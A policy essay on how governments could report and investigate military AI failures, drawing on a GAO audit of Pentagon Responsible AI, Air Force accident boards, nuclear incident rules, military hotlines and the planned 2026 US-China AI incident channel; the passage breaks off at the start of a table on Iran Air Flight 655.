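The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes's *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers therefore predate both the January 2026 strategy and the episode with the Chinese ship. Officials described their own projects,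 and GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. By February 2026, the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles that the Pentagon set out in 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This matters most for disclosure, because nobody can promise to report the failures of a system that may go unmonitored. The other seven expected monitoring, and nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. Alissa Czyz, who directed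 the review, told NPR that some projects were still at an early stage.

Bot Mutiny quotes a Marine Corps complaint from the audit that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where investigators would have to trace any error involving signals intelligence. It also quotes an Air Force complaint that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent in their data, algorithms or characteristics. An officer could therefore record which model failed but be unable to find out why.

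Oversight was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for Responsible AI, but the Pentagon had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components said collaboration would have helped with problems they had in that period. In April 2026, 29 of the programme's 64 lines of work were unfinished.

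GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but had made neither change by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Neither recommendation would create a register of failures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. His argument applies less to logging than to long reviews before deployment, because logging can run while the system is in use.

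Cuts to testing may also mean more faults first appear in operations. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route for new weapons. These figures cover all weapons, not only those with AI.

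### Two inquiries into one crash

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally investigates twice. A Safety Investigation Board looks for the cause solely to prevent another crash. An Accident Investigation Board then establishes the facts for the public, the families, the courts and any disciplinary case.

The safety board has about 30 days to do its work, according to Air Combat Command. It usually spends the first week to ten days gathering facts and the next two weeks on findings and recommendations. It can promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness, a contractor that built or maintained the equipment, or a foreign government that holds evidence. The Air Force may not use what they say to punish anyone or decide who is liable, and will not release it under freedom-of-information law. A witness who lies loses this protection. The board's analysis and conclusions also stay confidential.

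The second board receives only the factual part of the safety report and other unprotected evidence. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) normally requires a member who sees confidential material about the crash to leave the board. The board's report is public, and officers present it in person to the families of the dead. *10 USC 2254* also requires the service, on request, to release some unclassified tapes and scientific reports early, unless this would harm the investigation or national security.

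The safety board works faster, hears more candid testimony, and does not have to meet a heavy burden of proof. But it loses most of its power to persuade outsiders, because they see neither the testimony nor the reasoning. The accident board can answer to families and courts, but it starts later and hears less from people who fear punishment. A suspicious reader may also wonder whether the confidential half contains the real cause. The shared factual part partly addresses this doubt, since both boards have to explain the same data.

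This pair would suit AI in some respects. Without fear of a lawsuit, an analyst would more readily admit to skipping a check, and a supplier might give investigators access to a proprietary model. The system's logs would go into the factual part, so the public inquiry would also have them.

The present rules would still miss many AI failures. Inquiries into hazards, the category closest to a near miss, carry no promise of confidentiality unless the Air Force's safety leadership approves an exception. An accident board is not mandatory after enemy action or suspected friendly fire, even though many of the worst AI failures would happen in combat. The law may require some other inquiry in those cases. In ground accidents, the board reports the facts but needs permission to state the cause. Similar rules for AI should require an investigation whenever an AI system misbehaves seriously, whatever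 the damage, and the public report should always give a cause.

Confidentiality could also stop a warning from reaching others who use the same model. The Air Force has faced this problem with military versions of civilian aircraft. Its safety centre passes the critical safety facts to the civil aviation authorities but withholds the protected testimony. It could do the same with a commercial AI model, whose supplier may have many civilian customers.

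### Rules made before the failure

A government that decides case by case can disclose the failures it can blame on a supplier and hide the rest. If it publishes a rule beforehand on which failures it must report, others can infer more from its silence. In the earlier example, half of the states with a near miss reported it, and there was an 11% chance that a silent state was hiding one. If the rule raised reporting to 90%, that chance would fall to about 2%.

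The rule also makes it riskier for a state to hide a failure. A state with no rule breaks no promise by staying silent, but once it has one, a single leak of a failure it should have reported proves a breach and casts doubt on its earlier reports. This deterrent depends on a real chance of a leak or an audit, because a state that expects neither can announce a rule and ignore it.

Nuclear power has had such rules for decades. The International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7.

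Officials rate an event on three counts: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radiation in, and the loss of safeguards. The highest of the three becomes the rating. The third count lets the scale cover near misses. If nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, officials look at how many safeguards were left to prevent an accident and how bad that accident could have been. An event with no safeguards left can reach at most level 3 on this count.

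The country where the event happened rates it, and the IAEA does not check the rating before publication. Japan put Fukushima at level 4 the day after the tsunami, at level 5 six days later and at level 7 a month after the disaster. Honest ignorance can explain such changes, but a recipient who sees only the first number may feel misled, so early ratings should carry the word "provisional". The scale also covers only civilian events.

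The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a treaty that obliges states to report certain accidents. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then report the likely course of events, measurements of the release and what it knows about the cause, and answer questions from affected states.

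The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", so it does not exempt reactors in warships. It does not list nuclear weapons, but states "may" report other accidents under a separate article, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily report those involving weapons. Even just after Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to report fallout from reactors but kept their discretion over weapons. They may draw a similar line for military AI and accept a duty only where a failure affects another state. The convention also sets no radiation level above which a release counts as significant, so a state can argue that it need not report a small release.

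### An illustrative scale for military AI

The following scale is an illustration, and no government uses it. It is based on the nuclear practice of rating an event on three criteria and keeping the highest rating.

| Level | Harm | Safeguards | Effect on another state | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The first check caught the error | None | The unit, through its log |
| 1 | Damage to own equipment | The error passed a check, but no forces moved | None | The service's safety office; the public, as a yearly count |
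| 2 | Injury to own personnel | Forces moved or aimed weapons because of the error | Its people, ships or territory were the mistaken target, without contact | Legislators and the state concerned |
| 3 | Any death, or injury to civilians | Only luck prevented deaths | An unintended border crossing, or damage to its property | The state concerned, within hours; then the public |
| 4 | Ten or more deaths | Not used: near misses stop at level 3 | Its forces went on alert or fired back | The state concerned, at once; other states and the public |

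Three invented incidents show how the levels would work. In the first, a translation tool turns "exercise" into "attack" in an intercepted message. One reviewer misses the error, but a second catches it before any forces move, so the incident is level 1.

In the second case, a reconnaissance drone mistakes one river for another, flies three kilometres into a neighbouring country and returns. Nobody is hurt and the neighbour seems not to have noticed, but the crossing alone makes the incident level 3. A government would most like to avoid this kind of report, since it would reveal the drone's route. Yet it would also improve the government's reputation the most, because the neighbour would learn of something it could not have discovered itself.

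In the third case, an air-defence system classifies a neighbour's cargo plane as a missile and shoots it down, killing four crew members. The deaths make this a level 3 incident. If the neighbour then puts its forces on alert, the incident rises to level 4, so the first rating must again be provisional.

The real Chinese ship case would be level 2, because aircraft took off and the mistaken target was another country's vessel. Under this scale, the United States would have had to notify China privately in the spring.

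### How states could game each threshold

Harm is the easiest threshold for outsiders to check, because bodies and wreckage are hard to hide. But a state can record dead civilians as fighters, or estimate the damage at just under the limit. It can also use exemptions. Under U.S. Air Force rules, the loss of a drone is not a reportable mishap if a commander decided beforehand that the mission was worth the risk, although the safety office must still report the loss by email. This exemption is sensible for drones sent into danger, but a government that wanted to hide AI failures could stretch a similar clause to cover almost any of them by declaring that it had accepted the risk. A harm threshold also excludes all near misses, including the one involving the Chinese ship.

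A threshold based on near misses would produce the most useful warnings, but it depends on honest reporting. A unit can call a near miss a routine correction, or avoid finding any by not looking. It can also file hundreds of trivial reports so that a serious one goes unnoticed. If commanders treat a low count as a success, units will report fewer near misses. Outsiders should therefore worry more about a large force that reports no near misses than about one that reports many.

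Rivals care most about effects across borders, and the affected state can sometimes confirm them with its own radar or witnesses. But a state may report only what it thinks the other side has already seen. It can also claim that the border is in dispute, or that a ship on the high seas is on nobody's territory. A rule that covered only territory would have missed the Chinese ship in international waters, so the rule should also name ships, aircraft and citizens. Failures that harm only the state's own people would still go unreported.

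A state could avoid all three thresholds by saying that AI had nothing to do with the incident. After the strike on the school in Minab, people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, and outsiders could not check. The duty to report should therefore apply whenever an AI system contributed to the decision, even if nobody yet knows whether it was at fault. This would include some cases that turn out to be purely human errors, but that is better than letting the state decide whether AI was at fault before any investigation begins.

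### Proposals for sharing and investigating incidents

Most proposals for international rules are less exact than this. Shoker and colleagues recount that in 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, especially in the air and at sea. It was meant to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about how far a human had intended a machine's actions. Participants at the 2023 workshop proposed a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). They thought it might need a body like the emergency response teams that coordinate warnings about cyberattacks.

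They suggested protecting secrets with methods from other industries, such as removing names from reports or giving the reports to a trusted third party. These methods work better for engineers who want to learn from a fault than for a rival who wants to know whether an attack was deliberate. The rival needs an explanation of a particular event, which a report can't give once the place, date and unit have been removed.

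After nearly two years of unofficial talks, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe went a little further in a December 2024 white paper on testing. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary by an American think tank, lists 22 practices. One is that governments should consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI, in both exercises and operations. Another is that they should share what they learn from developing and using such systems.

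Exercises would be a good place to start. No enemy is present, instruments are already running, and a state can admit a failure there without admitting that it nearly started a war. Two rivals could each investigate a failed exercise by the same agreed method and compare how they did it without revealing details of the systems. But the experts did not speak for their governments, and the summary does not define "high consequence". The United States and China have also not settled which incidents should go through their new channel.

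## Notifying a rival in the first hours

A rule on which failures to report does little to help a neighbour already tracking a missile on radar. The neighbour's commanders will act on what they know then, while the launching state may need weeks to understand what went wrong. The launching state therefore has to send a notification before it knows the cause, and that notification has to reach the people watching the radar.

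### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. AI had no known part in the launch, but the failure of an automated weapon could look the same to a rival. According to Pakistan's military, its air defence centre detected the missile over India at 18:43 local time. The missile then turned towards Pakistan and crashed at 18:50 near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country. It carried no warhead and damaged property but killed nobody.

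The two armies' directors of military operations have a hotline, and their staffs usually speak on it every week. India did not use it to report the launch. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its own first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If that is right, India gave Pakistan no help in deciding not to retaliate.

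A Pakistani military spokesman described the missile's flight at a press conference on the evening of 10 March and asked India to explain it. India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened. The ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, expressed regret and announced a high-level court of enquiry.

Pakistan replied on 12 March, asking why India had waited to inform it until Pakistan made the incident public. It also asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, whether India kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and whether the armed forces had really been in control of this one. Pakistan said an internal Indian inquiry was not enough and demanded a joint one.

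India never agreed to a joint inquiry. On 15 March, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament that the missile system was safe and that the government was reviewing its procedures. The US State Department said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident. On 23 August, the Indian Air Force announced that the government had dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan rejected this as inadequate and again demanded a joint inquiry. One of the officers contested his dismissal in a Delhi court, where the air force said that the crew had known the missiles' connectors were still plugged in and had failed to stop the launcher's commander.

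India first blamed a technical malfunction and later human error. The defence ministry may have believed its first explanation, but it named a cause before the inquiry had begun, and the later finding made that explanation look like an excuse. The ministry could have reported the launch on the first evening and said the missile carried no warhead, without naming a cause.

India also had a rule to follow and a working hotline. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999, the two governments had promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could start a nuclear war. India could argue that an unarmed conventional missile did not qualify, and a state can usually find such an argument when the rule lets it judge which of its own incidents to report. The hotline worked well enough in May 2025 for the two directors to agree on a ceasefire over it.

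A warning during the missile's flight would have been much stronger evidence of an accident than the same statement two days later, because an attacker would not want to reveal where its missile is heading while the target can still shoot it down. Suppose a state sends such a warning in 25% of accidents, because crews rarely react in time, and in 5% of deliberate attacks. If the recipient initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an accident, a warning raises that estimate to 83%. Without a warning, the estimate falls only to 44%, so an honest state that is too slow to send one loses little.

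### The notice that missed the radar crews

A notice sent weeks early can also fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries through diplomatic channels weeks before, but nobody in Moscow told the crews of the early-warning radars.

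The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was larger than earlier ones from the site. It looked to the Russian crews like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the commanders of the nuclear forces. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

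Some specialists think that later accounts exaggerated the danger. Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, also had reasons to tell a dramatic story. But the episode shows how a true and timely notice can be useless to the people who need it. Norway had also announced a launch window of several weeks, which a radar crew would find hard to match to a single dot on a screen. A short message on the day, with the time and direction of the launch, would have been more useful to them.

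An acknowledgement from a foreign ministry proves only that a diplomat has the message. The state disclosing the failure can also ask for one from the rival's military command that monitors the air or sea, and call that command directly if none comes.

### What to send before the cause is known

The best sender is a duty officer at a national command centre who has standing permission to send a notice. The unit that made the mistake has reasons to delay, and a head of government may be asleep or want to wait for a better explanation. Ministers can decide in advance which facts the officer may release without asking, and keep the right to approve any apology or statement about the cause.

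The state should send the notice over a military line and send the same text to the rival's foreign ministry, because recipients compare versions. How quickly it must do so depends on how soon the rival might act. If a missile is in flight, the state has minutes. If it has already called off a boarding, as with the Chinese ship, a day might be soon enough.

The following model notice is for an invented case, in which a reconnaissance drone strays across a border.

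| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Heading | Message 1, sent at 14:20 UTC by our national command centre |
| Facts | At 14:07 UTC, one of our reconnaissance drones crossed your border at the coordinates below, flying north-east at 3,000 metres. It is unarmed. An AI system was steering it. We have found no order for it to cross. |
| Unknowns | We do not know why it left its route. It may have malfunctioned, an operator may have made an error, or someone may have interfered with it. |
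| Steps taken | At 14:12 UTC we ordered it to return, and it has not responded. We have grounded all drones of this type near your border. We will not send aircraft to recover it. If you shoot it down, we will not treat that as a hostile act. |
| Next message | We will write again on this line at 15:30 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. |

"We have found no order" is a weaker claim than "nobody ordered it", but the officer can check it in ten minutes and it will stay true whatever the inquiry finds. An honest state gives up little by permitting the other side to shoot the drone down, since it has probably lost the aircraft already, while a state that was spying would lose its mission. The sender does not ask what the other side's radar saw, because that question would look like spying. The sender also sets a time for the next message, so the recipient has less reason to read an hour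 of silence as guilt.

A fast notification is more likely to contain errors, and a rival may take an error for a lie. On the day the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, told reporters that the aircraft had been descending and was outside the commercial air corridor. Both statements were wrong. Crowe was repeating the ship's reports, but many Iranians never believed the shooting was a mistake.

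A short notice is less likely to need correcting. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a notice with ten statements has about a 60% chance of needing no correction, while one with four has about an 81% chance. Listing doubtful matters as unknown also helps, because adding a fact later looks better than withdrawing a claim. If a stated fact turns out to be wrong, the discloser should correct it in the next scheduled message, before the rival finds the mistake, and explain how it arose.

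If a state waits for certainty, the rival may publish its own version first, as India found. The state then seems to admit only what others have already proved. Notifying the rival early is also risky, because it can reveal a failure the rival had not noticed.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, which are easier to translate exactly than speech, and operators tested it every hour. One early message closely resembled the model notice. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. Within hours, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and asked him to inform the proper parties.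 Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could start a nuclear war. The state whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also notify the other when a warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must announce in advance any launch of a missile that will travel beyond its own territory towards the other. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

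Neither government seems to have treated its own false alarms as reportable. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the computers of the North American air defence command and showed a large Soviet attack. Moscow learned of this from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter. Washington sent a sharp reply. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The Soviet Union told nobody, and the story became public only in the 1990s. The agreement's wording let each state decide for itself whether an alarm had "created a risk", so both could stay silent about near misses.

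The agreement on incidents at sea that the two navies' leaders signed in May 1972 was narrower and worked better. Soviet and American warships had been shadowing each other, sometimes close enough to collide. The agreement forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, to launch objects towards them, or to shine searchlights on their bridges. Aircraft may not simulate attacks on ships either. Each side must warn mariners of dangerous activities on the high seas, usually three to five days in advance. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, and meet once a year to review them.

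American officials said that dangerous encounters became less common, although the agreement did not end them. It dealt with behaviour that both crews could see and often film, so a captain did not need to prove intent. The officers who met each year were sailors who knew the problem, and they kept their complaints out of the newspapers. The meetings continued even after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement's geographical limit caused trouble in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The two governments disagreed about what rules applied there.

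The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to open, relied even more on routine. Since 1988, staff in Washington and Moscow have worked day and night, exchanging written notifications in fixed formats. They began with advance notices of missile launches and later added those required by arms control treaties. Under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

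Most of these messages were routine, such as a report that a missile had moved from one base to another. But they kept the equipment working and got each staff used to receiving notices without alarm. They are weaker evidence of how the centres would perform in an emergency, when the hotline remained the link between leaders. In 2013, Washington and Moscow added a way to ask about cyber incidents through the centres, so that they could clear up misunderstandings. The United States reportedly used it in October 2016 to accuse Russia of interfering in the presidential election and warn it against doing so.

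### The US-China channel

On 20 September 2026, Washington proposed to Beijing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters about it after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The US trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips. Excluding them may have disappointed Beijing, but it kept incident notification separate from a demand that either side was sure to reject.

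China was slow to confirm the proposal. On 24 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, and the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, referred the question to the department responsible (*中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, from the business news outlet Yicai, 2026). The same day, a commerce ministry spokesperson said only that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

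Both governments announced the channel after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are short and differ in small ways.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
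| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House wrote that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government did not. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but if American officials later took the term to mean only the most advanced models, they could leave out an older targeting program that Chinese officials would count as AI.

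Armed forces may use a different line. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China's statement after the visit also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the one-page statement gave few details.

US and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to the US account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), stressed avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentioned AI. By mid-November, disagreements inside the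 US administration were slowing a US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

Bessent gave the fullest description of the AI channel in a speech on 10 November. The US and China could each promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Bessent described the channel as something yet to be established. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that he also said cooperation would not mean the two countries' interests always aligned.

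A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not announced a date for the November dialogue. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A channel between two states need not conflict with Trump's position, since it would not restrict what either may build.

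Neither government has publicly linked the channel to the near miss with the Chinese ship. Bessent made the proposal two days after CNN published its story, so a connection is plausible. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, treats the near miss as the direct cause, but notes that neither side has said so. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the ship, a spokesperson claimed not to know about it. The proposal probably had other causes too, since American officials had planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents at the talks, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites.

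The near miss is still a useful test of the channel. The failure began with a military chatbot, but the Treasury leads the AI talks for the United States, and China handles them as part of the trade consultations. An officer at Special Operations Command would not normally call the Treasury or China's trade officials. If the military memorandum creates a second line, the office running each line might assume the other had sent the notice, or the two might send different accounts. A simple remedy would be one duty desk in each capital that sends every urgent notice, whichever department it comes from.

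### Who decides what counts as an incident

Wang reports that the American side wanted the channel only for AI incidents that might seriously threaten national security. Examples included an AI system that gets out of control and causes damage, incidents involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, leaks of technology, and attacks on critical facilities. A high threshold helps because a stream of trivial alerts would teach each side to ignore the line. But it is unclear from the published statements whether each government judges the threat alone or both judge it together.

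In Wang's reading, China's main concern is that one side will write the definition and then use the channel to put pressure on the other whenever it likes. Wang is a commentator, not an official, but the worry has a practical basis. Washington could declare a fault in a Chinese company's model a security threat and demand an explanation, while classing errors by American chatbots as routine. The American warning to Moscow in 2016 shows that a line meant for accidents can also be used to make accusations.

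Chinese officials have other reasons for caution. On 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the new mechanism reflected the American preference for a narrow alert system over China's broader programme for governing AI. Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and that the United Nations should remain the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

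If the sender decided when a notice was required, each state would be protected from such demands, but the arrangement would repeat the weakness of the 1971 agreement, under which both superpowers kept quiet about false alarms. If the recipient decided, it could use the channel to interrogate the sender. The two governments could instead agree on a short list of effects that require a notice, however serious either side thinks they are. One item might be "an AI system contributed to an operation in which armed forces moved towards the other side's ships, aircraft or territory by mistake", which would cover the case of the Chinese ship. A state could still hide such a case, but it could not claim afterwards that the case fell below the threshold.

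For anything not on the list, either side could volunteer a notice or ask a question. The other side would have to acknowledge the question but could decline to answer it. The two sides could then discuss disputed cases in private at an annual meeting, like the one for incidents at sea, and add to the list. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

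### Calls that nobody answered

A clear definition will not help if nobody answers the call. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island on 1 April 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. The two countries set up a direct telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister and China refused. Its defence ministry said the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

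China has also suspended contact to express displeasure. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders and two other series of military meetings. They resumed only after President Joe Biden met Xi in November 2023. American officials see such refusals as reckless. Many Chinese strategists answer that a reliable hotline makes American crews feel safer operating close to China, where the strategists think they should not be. This is more than an excuse, because a hotline that made dangerous patrols easier would work against Beijing's interests.

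A rival may also stay silent for ordinary reasons. A Chinese officer who takes an unexpected call may have no authority to say anything, and the political leadership may need hours to agree on a reply. A written notice avoids part of this problem because a duty officer can send a standard receipt confirming only that the message arrived, without accepting the sender's account or agreeing to talk. The discloser should also send the notice to the other state's embassy and be prepared to act safely even if no reply comes.

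Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are one possible model. If the two governments used the AI channel every week to send something harmless, such as the dates of public AI standards meetings, duty officers would have seen messages on it before an accident happened. Regular use would also make a refusal to communicate easier to notice.

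### Encounters between machines

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on autonomous incidents that would adapt the 1972 naval rules to drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The case for it is strong at sea and in the air, where these vehicles increasingly meet with no crew on board to judge whether a close pass is a threat. The rules could set minimum distances, ban simulated attacks, and require a signal that marks a vehicle as uncrewed. They could also require notice within an hour when a vehicle leaves its assigned area.

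But an outsider cannot see whether software or a distant pilot steered a drone. If the agreement excused autonomous mistakes more readily than human ones, states would call every provocation autonomous. It should therefore hold a state equally responsible for a dangerous manoeuvre whether software or a person was steering, just as the 1972 rules apply regardless of what a captain intended. States will also be reluctant to explain in advance how their vehicles react, because a rival could use that knowledge to bait them. The agreement can avoid this problem by regulating how vehicles move and letting states keep their programs secret.

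Such an agreement would not have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, because people planned that boarding and flew the aircraft, and the AI error was in a document. Rules for encounters can reduce collisions between machines, but failures in intelligence and planning still need a broader notification channel.

States can rehearse notifying a rival before they have to rely on the procedure. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has used a tabletop exercise on incident response, in which participants talk through an invented event and decide what they would do. Such an exercise is a simple way to discover that two ministries each expect the other to send the notice, or that the two sides use the same word differently. Diplomats can also take part without revealing a real weapon's faults. But participants who promise to notify a rival at once are not risking a career,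 a secret or a war, so a good result is weak evidence of what the same government would do in a real crisis.

Drills on the real line would test more. Each side could send an unannounced practice message every month, clearly marked as a drill, and record how long the other took to acknowledge it and pass it to its air and naval commands. The first few drills should take place during office hours, and later ones at three in the morning on a public holiday.

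## Telling the public

After a duty officer has warned the rival, the government still has to decide what to tell everyone else. It can keep the matter between the two governments, announce it, or announce part of it and keep the rest private.

### Private notice or public statement

A private notice leaves the rival free to do nothing. If Washington had quietly told Beijing in the spring about the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, Chinese officials could have complained and done nothing more. After a public announcement, they would have had to show their own citizens that they were responding. Governments have kept dangerous facts quiet for this reason before. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War, and American officials knew but said nothing. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that the American officials feared public anger would push them into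 a wider war.

A public statement is better evidence than a private one because it is riskier for the speaker. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz described an invented crisis to more than 1,100 American adults. Some read that the president stayed out of it, and others that the president threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. Tomz tested threats, but voters and journalists can similarly hold a public claim of an accident against a government. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki argued that private threats can also work, because a rival can back down without public humiliation.

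If nobody has died and no outsider has noticed, a private notice may be enough at first, as long as the government includes the incident in a published yearly count. If people have died, the government needs to send the private notice and tell the public within hours, because the public will hear about it anyway. The government should assume that any private notice may leak, and leave out anything it would be ashamed to see in a newspaper.

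The public text cannot always be identical to the private one. Suppose an air-defence battery has shot down a neighbour's cargo plane, and the army has switched off automatic firing along the border until it knows why. Airlines and citizens would be glad to hear this, but an enemy air force could exploit it. The army can give the neighbour's air traffic controllers the details and tell the public only that it has acted to protect civilian flights. The public text can be vaguer as long as it never contradicts the private one.

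### Iran Air Flight 655

Early on 3 July 1988, the Pentagon announced that American forces had shot down an Iranian F-14 fighter. Later that day, it acknowledged that the USS Vincennes had destroyed an airliner, killing all 290 people on board. President Ronald Reagan regretted the deaths but called the shooting a "proper defensive action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988). Most of the details Admiral William Crowe gave reporters were wrong. The corrections below come from the official inquiry, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and a US Navy history, Cox's *The Fog of War* (2018).

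| Early official claim | Later finding |
|---|---|
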